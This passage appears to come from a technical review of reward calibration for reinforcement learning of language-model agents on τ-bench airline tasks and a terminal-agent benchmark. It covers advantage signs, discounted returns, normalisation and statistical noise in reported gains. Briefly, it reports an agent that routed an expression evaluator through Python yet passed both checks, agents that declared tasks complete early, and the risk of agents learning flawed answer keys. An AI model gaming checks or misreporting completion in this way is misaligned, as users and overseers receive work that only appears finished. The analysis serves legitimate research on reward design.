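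The rewards are not proportional to the gaps either. If a gap of +67.1 gave a reward of 1, a gap of +8.4 would give 0.13, but the matching rule gives a partial match more than 0.5. The two negative gaps would give −0.02 and −1.13, neither of which is close to the −0.1 for state-changing turns. Modecrua and colleagues seem to have used the audit as a guide and picked round numbers by hand. That may well be wiser than following the formula, but their results therefore don't test it.

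The exact-match gap was bound to be large because the verifier checks for the results of the reference actions. The findings about the other tiers, where the designers' intuition had been wrong, are more useful.

### How a positive reward can suppress an action

Step 5 is necessary because training acts on advantages computed from the rewards. In the first dense version of the airline rewards, two tiers had advantages of the wrong sign because of how the training algorithm combines per-turn rewards with the outcome reward.

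The algorithm is a variant of MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), which Wei, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025). At each turn, the original version samples several actions from the same point in the conversation and normalises their rewards against each other. It then adds the normalised reward for the final outcome. In a two-turn search task, this got 50% of answers exactly right, compared with 33% when the same rewards were merged into one total.

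Sampling alternatives at every turn requires too many rollouts for long conversations. With four samples per turn, a two-turn conversation needs four rollouts, but a ten-turn conversation needs 4⁹, or 262,144. Modecrua and colleagues therefore compare turns at the same position in separate rollouts, such as the third turn of one conversation against the third turn of the others. By then the conversations may have diverged. One agent may be cancelling a booking while another is still asking for the customer's name, and the second agent gets a low score even though its question is a good one.

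Suppose two of four agents make an exact match at turn 3, for a reward of 1, and the other two do a lookup, for a reward of 0.3. The mean is 0.65, so the lookups get an advantage of −0.87 even though their reward is positive. As in the earlier group where every rollout failed, shrinking all the rewards together by lowering the overall scale $\alpha$ would not change this part of the advantage.

The outcome advantage can also outweigh a turn's own reward. In a group of four rollouts with two successes, each failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.87. In Modecrua and colleagues' account, a turn with a small positive reward may contribute only +0.05, so in a failed rollout its total is −0.82 and training suppresses it. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because when three of the four rollouts succeed, the one failure has an outcome advantage of −1.5.

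This explanation is incomplete because the same kind of turn also appears in successful rollouts, where its total is +0.92. If each of the four rollouts contains one such turn, the outcome terms cancel and the small reward still reinforces the turn. The outcome causes net suppression only if the turns are concentrated in failures. With one lookup in each success and three in each failure, the totals add up to 2 × 0.92 − 6 × 0.82, or about −3.1. The read-only row suggests that the airline logs had a milder imbalance of this kind. The designer should add up a tier's advantages over all rollouts, not just the failed ones, to see whether training suppresses it.

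### Discounted returns and a smaller outcome term

As a remedy, Modecrua and colleagues credit each turn with some of the rewards that come after it and multiply the outcome advantage by $\lambda = 0.3$.

The first part comes from Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, who trained a model to solve mathematics problems with the help of code. They replace the reward of turn $j$ with its discounted return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones, each shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for every turn of delay:

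$$R_j = r_j + \gamma\, r_{j+1} + \gamma^2 r_{j+2} + \dots$$

Ding and colleagues then normalise over all turns of all rollouts together, which avoids comparing turns position by position. They treat the outcome as the reward of the last turn. Modecrua and colleagues also keep a separate outcome term, so they call their version a hybrid. They use $\gamma$ = 0.9.

Take a failed rollout in which the agent looks up the booking (reward 0), cancels it correctly (reward 1), and then makes an unauthorised payment to the customer (reward −0.1). Half of the group succeeded, so the outcome advantage is −0.87. Before any normalisation of the returns, the figures are:

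| Turn | Own reward | Discounted return | Return plus full outcome term | Return plus 0.3 × outcome term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0 | 0.82 | −0.05 | +0.56 |
| Correct cancellation | 1 | 0.91 | +0.04 | +0.65 |
| Unauthorised payment | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.97 | −0.36 |

With the smaller outcome term, training would reinforce the two good turns and suppress the bad one. The lookup no longer needs its own reward because it gets credit from the cancellation that follows.

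Both parts are needed. Even with the smaller outcome term, a turn worth +0.05 ends at −0.21 if nothing useful follows it. Discounting can also credit the wrong turns, since a pointless search just before a correct cancellation gets as much credit as the lookup. Normalising the returns subtracts their mean, so a turn with a positive return can still get a negative advantage if most other turns have higher returns. Step 5 is still needed with the hybrid.

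There is little outside evidence on how well discounting works over long conversations. Ding and colleagues raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.8% to 51.3%, but their rollouts had at most three turns, and the gain also reflects partial rewards for failed attempts whose code resembled that of successful ones.

### A second round of calibration

Suppose the designer has given correct cancellations a reward of 0.71 and trained the airline agent for a while. A new batch of 100 rollouts contains 85 successes, and the designer repeats the audit:

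| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with a correct cancellation | 54 of 60 | 84 of 85 |
| Failures with a correct cancellation | 8 of 40 | 13 of 15 |
| Phi | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Success rate with a correct cancellation | 87% | 87% |
| Success rate without one | 16% | 33% (1 of 3) |

(The one success without a cancellation was a request that the airline's rules forbade.)

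Phi has fallen by almost two thirds because the agent now nearly always gets the cancellation right, so most of the remaining failures have some other cause. Psychometricians call this restriction of range. A customer who is entitled to a cancellation still can't get one unless the agent cancels the booking, and a correct cancellation leads to success as often as before. The AUC, which changes little when only the success rate changes, also falls here.

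A literal update would cut the reward from 0.71 to 0.25, or remove it with a threshold of 0.3. The new estimate is also fragile, because it depends on the three rollouts without a cancellation. If one of the two that failed had succeeded, phi would have been 0.10.

The cut may do no harm, because the outcome reward still penalises a missed cancellation, and the cancellation reward has little effect anyway in groups where every rollout cancels correctly. But if the agent starts missing cancellations, the reward that would correct this is now weaker. The correlation would then rise again as more rollouts missed the cancellation, and the next audit would restore the reward. The weight could swing back and forth, and the agent would have to get worse before each increase.

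More frequent automatic updates would increase this risk. Modecrua and colleagues propose automating their procedure as *Empirical Discriminative Gating*, which would periodically recompute the tier weights from correlations in recent rollouts. They describe it as future work and have apparently not published results for it.

The closest published method, described earlier, is by Sheng and colleagues. A model writes criteria for its own mathematical reasoning, and the reward uses only those that correlate with correct answers. The check runs separately for each question during training, so the method immediately drops any criterion that every attempt satisfies. To replace such criteria, the method also rewards the model for the share of its proposed criteria that pass the check. The average correlation between criteria and correct answers rose during training with this extra reward and stayed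 flat without it. The model's final accuracy was also lower without the extra reward, though still higher than that of a model trained on outcomes alone.

Replacing saturated criteria makes sense when the model can write new ones. An airline task has a fixed set of necessary actions, so the designer can't replace cancelling the booking with something more informative. The designer could still follow Sheng and colleagues in using the correlation only to decide whether a criterion counts toward the reward, and taking its weight from an importance score that the model assigns. A falling correlation would then not gradually shrink the reward.

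### Safeguards for repeated updates

The simplest safeguard is to leave a component's weight unchanged when the component hardly varies, because the rollouts then add too little evidence to justify a change. In the second round, for example, only 3 of 100 rollouts lack a correct cancellation. A designer might require at least 20 rollouts with the component and 20 without it before changing its weight. The exact minimum is a matter of judgement, but it should apply to the smaller of the two groups.

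Keeping old rollouts in the sample also helps. With both rounds pooled, phi for the cancellation is 0.63, much closer to the original value. But the later policy cancels correctly more often and succeeds more often, so pooling will inflate phi for anything else that increased during training. The pooled data are therefore better for deciding whether to keep a component than for setting its exact weight.

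Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, built several safeguards into a system that designs rewards for simulated robots. A language model writes the reward components, the system trains a robot with them, and it then recalculates their weights. Four of its features would carry over to the airline agent:

- **Smoothing.** Each new score is a weighted average of the latest measurement and the previous score. With equal weights, the cancellation's reward would go from 0.71 to 0.48 and then to 0.37 if phi stayed at 0.25. This protects against one noisy batch but only delays a persistent fall.
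- **A second opinion.** A language model also rates how relevant each component is to the task, and the weight combines this rating with the correlation. A necessary step can thus keep a substantial weight after its correlation has dropped.
- **Rollback.** If every new set of components performs worse than the best earlier result by more than a set margin, the system returns to the previous set.
- **A bonus for neglected components.** Components that the system has seldom used get a temporary boost when it chooses which ones to include, so that one bad measurement doesn't exclude them for good.

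The system also never assigns negative weights. A component with a negative correlation gets a small weight instead, which is a safer default when the correlation may be misleading.

This system correlates a component's average reward with the robot's performance over a training run, whereas the airline procedure compares successes with failures. Almost anything that rises during training will correlate with performance, so the system also correlates changes in the reward with changes in performance.

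In a test on three tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the calculated weights with ones chosen by the language model. Average performance fell to 64% of the full system's. Most of the loss came from one block-stacking task, where the score fell from 0.31 to 0.04. The full system's results on that task also varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.24). The test kept the language model's judgement but removed the rest of the weighting method all at once, so it can't show how much the correlation, the smoothing and the bonus each contributed.

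Another approach sets each component's weight by its distance from a target. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a small model to judge answers, compares each component's average reward with its target every few steps and makes a larger correction when the gap is larger. With a target of 95%, the airline agent's cancellation rate of 97% would need very little correction, while a drop to 80% would need much more. This method responds to a relapse without waiting for enough failures to produce a correlation. It doesn't test whether the component was worth rewarding in the first place, so the designer would still need the first audit.

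### How normalisation changes the weights

Even a carefully chosen weight may not have the intended effect, because normalisation comes afterwards. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, point out that with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same pair of advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. So when one rollout earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

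They also tested how a mathematics model responds to different weights on a reward for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The designer therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether a cut like the one from 0.71 to 0.25 in the second round will have a large effect or almost none.

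Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO's separate normalisation, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong answers also increased from 0.2% to 12.3%. For the airline agent, the equivalent would be rewarding steps only in successful rollouts. This would stop the agent from collecting rewards in failed conversations, but it would also remove all guidance on tasks where every attempt fails, where dense rewards could help most.

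Normalising each component separately creates a further change that depends on how often the component varies. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show that each group in which a component varies then contributes the same total of squared advantages. The component's overall influence therefore depends on the share of groups in which it varies. For a yes-or-no component that appears in a share $p$ of rollouts, with $G$ rollouts per group, that share is

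$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

if $p$ is the same for every task. With four rollouts per group, the correct cancellation varies in 83% of groups in the first round ($p$ = 0.62) but only 11% in the second ($p$ = 0.97). Its influence has already dropped sharply before the designer touches the weight.

Density-aware reward aggregation, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, compensates by multiplying each component's advantages by a factor of up to 5. To get this factor, divide the highest share of groups in which any component varies by the share in which the given component varies, then take the square root. In the second round, the success label varies in 48% of groups and the cancellation reward in 11%, so the cancellation reward's multiplier would be √(0.48 / 0.11), or about 2. A correlation update would instead cut that reward to about a third.

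In their mathematics experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the correction reached 99% compliance with a length limit after 50 to 56 steps, compared with 142 under GDPO. But the version that enlarges both positive and negative advantages had lower accuracy after 50 steps, 56.0% against 57.5%. A version that enlarges only the positive ones reached 58.3%. In a smaller model, giving the length reward a fixed weight of 5 also lowered accuracy compared with adjusting the weight during training.

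The density correction makes sense only for reward components that have already passed an audit, because it would boost a useless reward that rarely varies just as it boosts the cancellation reward. The correction and the correlation update also partly offset each other if both run automatically, so the reward designer should log each component's share of the final advantages and use those shares to adjust the weights.

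## Iterative Reward Calibration on airline tasks: the training results

Modecrua and colleagues trained two language models with their calibrated rewards, and the models scored 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points higher than with a reward for success alone. Both margins are well within the noise of the test. The evidence that their original, uncalibrated rewards did harm is stronger, but they estimate that most of the gap in scores came from a difference in learning rate.

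### The training runs

Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time, and it had already been trained on another model's written reasoning. Both were trained on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, with the model DeepSeek-V3 simulating the customer. They were tested on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, an updated version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. Each model attempted every task four times, making 200 conversations per model.

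| Reward | Pass rate, 4B model | Pass rate, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Sparse (success only) | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Uncalibrated dense | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Uncalibrated dense, new advantage formula | not reported | 56.5% |
| Calibrated dense | 66.7% | 69.5% |

The 56.5% run kept the uncalibrated rewards but computed advantages with discounted returns and a smaller outcome term. (It also trained for 251 steps instead of 187.)

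These results help show whether the uncalibrated rewards did harm and, separately, whether calibrated rewards work better than a reward for success alone.

### Sampling error

For a pass rate of 66.7% over 200 independent simulations, the standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 200), or 3.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Calibration's advantages of 2.1 and 1.5 points are each less than half of that.

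The simulations are not independent, though, because each task appears four times. The 30B model with the sparse reward passed 68% of simulations and passed all four trials on 44% of tasks. That second figure would be about 21% if every trial had the same independent 68% chance of passing, and 68% if the four trials of a task always agreed. Under a standard model of varying task difficulty (a beta distribution), 44% implies a correlation of about 0.43 between trials of the same task. This correlation increases the standard error of each score by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.43), or about 1.5, to about 5 points.

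Comparing two models on the same tasks can recover some of this precision, because a hard task lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends computing the difference on each task and taking the standard error of those differences. Modecrua and colleagues have not published results for each task, but their totals allow a rough estimate of this standard error. It would be about 3.5 points if one reward raised the chance of success equally on every task, and about 7 if the tasks that were hard for one model were unrelated to those that were hard for the other.

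The models were tested at temperature 0, meaning they always chose their most likely next word, but repeated runs can still differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on 500 programming tasks and found that the standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. Scaled to 50 tasks with four trials each, that is 1.5 × √10 / √4, or 2.4 points. This is almost the same as the 2.5 points of noise from repeated trials estimated from the airline figures.

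These calculations leave out the randomness of training itself. Each score appears to come from a single training run, and a second run with the same settings could give a different model.

(The 4B scores are also slightly odd, since 200 simulations can only give multiples of 0.5%. They would fit if one or two simulations went missing each time: 127 of 199 is 63.8%, and 132 of 198 is 66.7%. This would hardly affect the comparisons.)

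### Did the uncalibrated rewards do harm?

The 30B model scored 14 points lower with the uncalibrated dense rewards than with the sparse one. That is between two and four standard errors, so test noise alone probably doesn't explain it. For the 4B model the gap was 7.3 points, or between one and two standard errors. Both models also scored lower than they had before training, by 4.0 and 6.5 points. Neither drop is conclusive, although seeing one in both models makes a real decline more likely.

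It is less clear that the rewards caused the 14-point gap. The paper's abstract attributes it to misalignment, in which the advantages push against the intended direction of a reward. A later analysis in the same paper divides the gap quite differently:

| Suggested cause | Share of the gap | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate in the dense run | 70% | 9.8 |
| Training signal spread over uninformative turns | 25% | 3.5 |
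| Advantages with the wrong sign | 5% | 0.7 |

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, was 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the sparse run and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the dense run. If the breakdown is right, the headline explanation is mostly wrong, because correcting the signs would recover less than one point and even a perfect set of dense rewards would recover only about four.

The percentages are rough because no run changed one factor at a time. Modecrua and colleagues support the 70% by noting that correct tool calls increased by 0.63 points per ten steps in the sparse run and by 0.15 in the dense run. But the sparse run lasted 60 steps and the dense run 187, so at those rates the total increases would be similar, at 3.8 and 2.8 points. A low learning rate could explain why the dense run didn't match the sparse run's 10-point gain. It can't easily explain why the dense run finished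 below the untrained model, since smaller updates should keep a model closer to where it started. That leaves a 4-point drop for the rewards to explain, which is small enough to be noise.

The 25% share is also hard to interpret because the paper's figures for the sparse run don't seem to fit a reward for the outcome alone. Such a reward gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage, so it can't single out the turns with correct calls. Yet the paper reports that 86.4% of the sparse run's training signal went to turns involving exact or partial matches, compared with 47.5% in the dense run, where another 26.5% went to lookups and other state-changing calls. The sparse version may also have included some reward for correct calls, in which case the comparison was between two dense rewards, or the percentages may measure something else.

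An earlier run of the 30B model makes the gap between the sparse and dense runs even harder to interpret. It used ordinary GRPO with a sparse reward for 480 steps and scored 54.0%, the same as the dense run. The multi-turn formula reduces to ordinary GRPO when all the rewards for individual turns are zero, so this run should have had the same kind of training signal as the sparse run that reached 68.0%, yet it scored 14 points lower.

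Training length is one possible reason. The 68.0% run stopped after 60 steps. With the 4B model, the sparse reward gave 64.6% after 60 steps, but performance fell significantly after step 70. The uncalibrated dense runs lasted 116 steps for the 4B model and 187 for the 30B model, so overlong training may have lowered their scores, in addition to their rewards.

The new advantage formula removed the sign errors, and the score rose from 54.0% to 56.5%. This adds a little more evidence in the expected direction, but the gain is smaller than the standard error, and the model still scored below its starting score of 58.0%.

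### Did calibration beat the sparse reward?

Modecrua and colleagues changed several things at once between versions of the 4B model, including the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour.

| Version of the 4B model | Learning rate | KL penalty | Steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 60 | 64.6% |
| Version 5: uncalibrated dense | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 116 | 57.3% |
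| Version 6: calibrated | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 180 | 59.1–66.7% |
| Version 7: calibrated | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 60 | 62.0% |
| Version 8: calibrated, with new argument matching and a new prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 430 | 68.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the sparse run and version 7, the calibrated run, because both used the same learning rate, KL penalty and number of steps. Version 7 scored 2.6 points lower. This undercuts the claim that calibration consistently helps, but the difference is also within the noise, so it is not evidence against calibration.

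The headline score of 66.7% is the top of the range for version 6. Modecrua and colleagues don't explain the range, which may cover several saved checkpoints or repeated tests. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. With five checkpoints of equal quality and 2.5 points of noise in each score, the best one would on average be 2.9 points too high. This happens to equal the model's whole reported improvement over its starting point. The middle of the range, 62.9%, is below both the sparse score and the untrained model. (Another table in the paper gives 69.3% for version 6 after 180 steps, which is above the top of its own range.)

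Version 8 did best, at 68.0%, but it also had new code for comparing tool arguments, a new prompt and far more training. The new prompt might have helped the untrained model too, but the paper reports no score for the untrained model with that prompt. Version 8 reached its score after 430 steps, while the sparse run deteriorated after 70, so calibrated rewards may make long training more stable. That could matter more than a gain of two points, but showing greater stability would require a sparse run of the same length with the same prompt.

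Changes in training settings can outweigh differences of this size. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on TextWorld, a text adventure game, with the same reward and algorithm throughout. Its success rate was 43% with a KL penalty of 0.001 and 78% with a penalty of 0.01. Doubling the learning rates then raised it to 90%.

The paper doesn't give the learning rate, KL penalty or number of steps for the 30B model's calibrated run. In that run, the model passed 53% of tasks in all four trials, compared with 44% with the sparse reward. This gain in reliability is larger than the 1.5-point gain in the pass rate, but with 50 tasks each of these shares has a standard error of about 7 points. A single test on 50 tasks can only give even percentages, so the 53% may be an average of two tests.

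### The test tasks

The test tasks are probably revised versions of the training tasks, although Modecrua and colleagues describe the two sets as non-overlapping. The test set comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced new telecom tasks but reviewed and refined the existing airline ones. *MUA-RL* (2025) likewise describes *τ²-Bench* as adding 114 telecom tasks to the retail and airline ones.

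Memorisation could then explain some of the improvement over the untrained models. It might also give the calibrated reward an advantage over the sparse one, because the calibrated reward directly encourages the model to reproduce the reference calls.

Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) estimate that task errors and ambiguities understated leading agents' success in five consecutive attempts by nearly 50%. A wrong answer key affects both the success label and the exact-match tier in the reward audit, because both depend on the same reference actions. An agent could also improve its score by learning the mistakes if the test retains them.

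The updated tasks also have faults. Barres and colleagues checked 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which the simulated customer made an error that prevented the agent from succeeding. Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench*, a later update, describes further corrections to the airline tasks, including fixes to wrong expected actions.

These changes also complicate the claim that the trained 4B model outperforms GPT-4.1. Modecrua and colleagues list GPT-4.1 at 49.4%, while Barres and colleagues reported 56% for it on the airline tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that later releases altered some tasks without changing their identifiers, and recommends comparing scores only within one release. The 4B model was already ahead of GPT-4.1 before training, at 63.8%.

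The paper also reports that the airline-trained 4B model passed 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks without training on either. It gives no scores for the untrained model in those domains, so these results don't show whether airline training helped.

### Reward density in TextWorld

Wang and Ammanabrolu's comparison of reward densities, introduced earlier, complements the airline results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 games, using TextWorld's built-in rewards for progress. The sparse version gave a reward about once every 10 steps, the moderately dense version once every 3, and the densest almost every step.

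Moving from the sparse to the moderately dense reward lowered success by 12 points with PPO but raised it by 20 with RLOO. PPO uses a second network to predict future rewards, while RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

If each score comes from 100 test games, as in their other TextWorld experiments, its standard error is about 5 points. The 12-point drop under PPO is then less than two standard errors and could be chance. The contrast between the algorithms is much clearer, since the effects of −12 and +20 points differ by 32, more than three standard errors. (The default learning rates also differed, so the algorithm may not be the only cause.)

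An audit before training would not have predicted this difference between the two algorithms. Both started from the same model, so their initial rollouts would have shown the same correlation between rewards and success.

### An experiment that would isolate calibration

A controlled test would train several copies of the same model with the same prompt, argument-matching code and KL penalty, and vary only the reward. One group would receive the sparse reward, another the uncalibrated dense rewards, and a third the calibrated ones. A fourth could receive the calibrated values shuffled between tiers. If the shuffled rewards worked as well as the calibrated ones, the measured correlations would not explain the improvement.

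Different rewards may work best at different learning rates, so the researchers should try the same few rates for each reward and choose among them on tasks outside the test set. They should also fix the number of training steps in advance, or publish scores at regular intervals, so that no reward benefits from a lucky checkpoint. Testing each reward with both the original and the new advantage formula would show whether calibration depends on the algorithm. Each combination needs several training runs with different random seeds.

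Training and test tasks should be separate. τ²-bench has an official airline split of 30 training and 20 test tasks, which *SENTINEL* (2026) describes, but 20 tasks are too few to detect small effects. Miller gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

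Here $K$ is the number of trials per task, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' variances across repeated trials, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is about 7.8.

The airline results suggest a variance of about 0.12 between trials. If calibration helped equally on every task ($\omega$ = 0), detecting a 5-point gain on 20 tasks would take about 39 trials per task, and a 2-point gain would take more than 240. If the benefit instead varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 20 tasks would have a standard error of at least 4.5 points, no matter how many trials the researchers ran.

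The telecom part of τ²-bench would suit this experiment better because its generator produces 2,285 tasks with known solutions. Under the same assumptions about variance, testing on 1,000 of them with four trials each would give a standard error of about 1 point for the difference, small enough to detect a gain of about 3 points. Barres and colleagues report an average cost of $0.059 per conversation with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer, so those 4,000 conversations would cost about $240 per trained model.

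## Partial credit for failed runs in a terminal agent

A terminal agent types commands into a computer's command line, for example to repair a broken program. Its verifier usually runs many checks on the result, so a designer can reward each check that passes, even when the task fails overall. In *Terminal-RSI*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way and found that failed rollouts earned half of all the reward. They then changed the formula so that every success earns more reward than any failure, which cut the failures' share to 29%. Most of this fall comes from adding the success label to the reward, so it is weak evidence that the partial credit is worth having.

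### Credit for each check passed

Most of the agent's training tasks have detailed checks of how the program it writes behaves. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes such tasks. The agent sees example inputs and outputs from scientific software and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the program on hidden inputs, compares the outputs, and checks for shortcuts.

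An earlier agent from the same team had a simpler reward. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) divided the number of passed checks by 20 on every task. They gave partial credit because many tasks were too hard for the model to finish. They used the number instead of the proportion so that passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task would earn more (0.5) than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one (0.1).

A single divisor is less suitable when some kinds of task have far more checks than others. Terminal-RSI therefore sorts tasks into families and began with the reward

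$$R = \frac{P}{D}$$

where $P$ is the number of checks passed, leaving out seven types of routine check, and $D$ is the 90th percentile of the number of checks in the task's family. The divisors range from 1 to 795. (If the verifier's report is missing or unreadable, the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.)

This formula has no separate term for success. Within a family, a failed rollout that passes 30 checks gets the same reward as a successful one that passes 30. The reward can exceed 1 because some tasks have more checks than their family's divisor.

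### The audit of 4,352 rollouts

Yang and colleagues then audited 4,352 recorded rollouts, of which 1,248 (29%) succeeded and 3,104 failed. Successful rollouts earned an average reward of 1.01, and failed ones earned 0.41. Because failures were about 2.5 times as common, they received 50.09% of the total reward.

Among the failed runs, 158 earned a reward of at least 1, about the average for a successful run, and 48 passed every check that ran but failed the final gate that determines success. Cases like these 48 are worth reading one by one, because the gate may test something the other checks miss, or it may be faulty.

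In 748 failures, the agent declared the task complete within ten turns. These rollouts earned 0.47 on average, more than the 0.41 for failures in general, so the reward did little to discourage the agent from stopping too soon. (Some of them continued after the declaration, and they may also have come from families whose checks are easier to pass.)

### A reward that puts success first

The replacement adds the success label and limits the partial credit:

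$$R = S + \frac{P}{P + D}$$

Here $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Take a rollout that passes 30 checks in a family with a divisor of 20. The partial credit is 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.60, so the rollout earns 0.60 if it fails and 1.60 if it succeeds. Other divisors give:

| Divisor $D$ | Old reward, either outcome | New reward, failure | New reward, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
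| 20 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.43 |

The fraction is always below 1, so every failure scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1. The margin between a failure on one task and a success on another can be small. A failure that passes 95 checks with a divisor of 5 scores 0.95, while a success that passes a single check with a divisor of 20 scores 1.05.

Each further check also adds less credit than the one before. With a divisor of 20, the first ten checks add 0.33 in total, but going from 30 to 40 checks adds only 0.07. The agent therefore benefits less from collecting additional checks on a task it can't finish.

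The new formula relies more heavily on the success label, so mistakes in the label affect the reward more. One test task was to write an expression evaluator in C and Rust. In one attempt, the final agent built the C and Rust parts but sent the expressions to Python. The attempt passed both of the verifier's checks and would receive the full extra point for success under this formula.

### Resetting the divisors between phases

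The agent went through two phases of reinforcement learning, the first with the old reward and the second with the new one. For the second phase, Yang and colleagues reset the divisors using rollouts from nine training steps:

1. If a family had at least 20 failures with a mean reward of 0.60 or more, they doubled its divisor.
2. Otherwise, if it had at least 30 rollouts that averaged 60 or more turns and a mean reward between 0 and 0.40, they divided its divisor by four.
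3. For one family, on container supply chains, they set the divisor to 12, the median number of checks passed in successful rollouts.

This doubled eight divisors, quartered nine and left 28 unchanged. The first rule lowers the reward for families where failures score highly, and the second raises it for families with long tasks and little reward.

Reducing the divisor from 20 to 5 can also weaken the incentive to make progress on long tasks with many checks, which may be the opposite of what the designer wants. The change raises the reward for the failed rollout in the table from 0.60 to 0.86, but training responds to differences in reward, and passing the 31st check now adds 0.004 instead of 0.008. Every check after the tenth adds less with a divisor of 5 than with a divisor of 20.

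Unlike recalibration by correlation, these rules don't compare successes with failures. If failures in a family average 0.60, the rule doubles the divisor whether successes average 0.65 or 1.50, even though the partial credit separates the two outcomes much better in the second case. The estimates are also rough because they come from 2,304 rollouts, only about 50 per family.

The divisors stay fixed within a phase because the training algorithm relies on predicted rewards. The agent attempts each task only once per training step, so there is no group of attempts to compare. It therefore trains with PPO, where the advantage depends on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction of a second network, the critic. If the divisors kept changing, identical rollouts would earn different rewards at different steps, and the critic's predictions would keep going out of date. In the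 T1 work, Yang and colleagues give another reason for a fixed divisor: dividing by the highest count in each batch would let one extreme rollout change the reward of all the others.

Each phase starts with four updates that train only the critic, which gives it time to adjust while the agent stays the same.

### What the share of reward measures

Yang and colleagues rescored the same 4,352 rollouts with the new formula and the new divisors:

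| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for successes | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Mean for failures | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Share of reward going to failures | 50.09% | 28.72% |
| Failures that score at least 1 | 158 | 0 |
| Mean for failures declared complete within ten turns | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The share of reward going to failures is easy to compute, and a high value is a good reason to look more closely. But it depends on how many rollouts fail. If $p$ is the success rate and $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the mean rewards of successes and failures, the share is

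$$\frac{(1-p)M_0}{(1-p)M_0 + pM_1}$$

With the old reward's means, the share would be 78% at a 10% success rate and 29% at a 50% success rate. An agent that improved from 29% to 50% success could therefore produce the whole reported fall in the share with no change to the reward. Rescoring the same rollouts avoids this problem, but comparing shares from different stages of training does not. The AUC is safer than the share for comparing stages, just as it is safer than a correlation.

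Adding a constant to every reward also changes the share, although it has no effect on what the agent learns. Adding 1 to all the old rewards would raise the failures' share to about 64%, but the critic would learn to predict the extra 1, so the advantages would end up the same.

Most of the fall to 28.72% comes from adding the success label $S$, which would bring the share down to about 34% with no other change to the old reward. Yang and colleagues report that the new divisors made the share slightly higher than it would have been with the old ones. They accepted this because the new divisors raised the mean reward in the nine families with long tasks from 0.23 to 0.32.

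### Testing the partial credit separately

The new total would pass any test of whether it separates successes from failures, because every success scores above every failure by construction. Its AUC is therefore exactly 1. The AUC would still be 1 if the designer replaced the partial credit with a random number between 0 and 1, and at a 29% success rate the resulting total would have a correlation of about 0.84 with success. The AUC would be 1 even if the partial credit rewarded failed checks, as long as the credit stayed below 1.

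The designer should therefore subtract $S$ and test the remainder. Examiners make the same correction to exam totals, and *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends it for questionnaires.

Subtracting $S$ from the rescored means leaves partial credit of 0.50 for successes and 0.24 for failures. Partial credit is higher for successes, as it should be, but some difference is inevitable because a rollout must pass checks to succeed. These means also pool families with different divisors and success rates. Comparing rollouts within each task would be better, but the audit averages fewer than two rollouts per task, so comparing them within each family is probably best.

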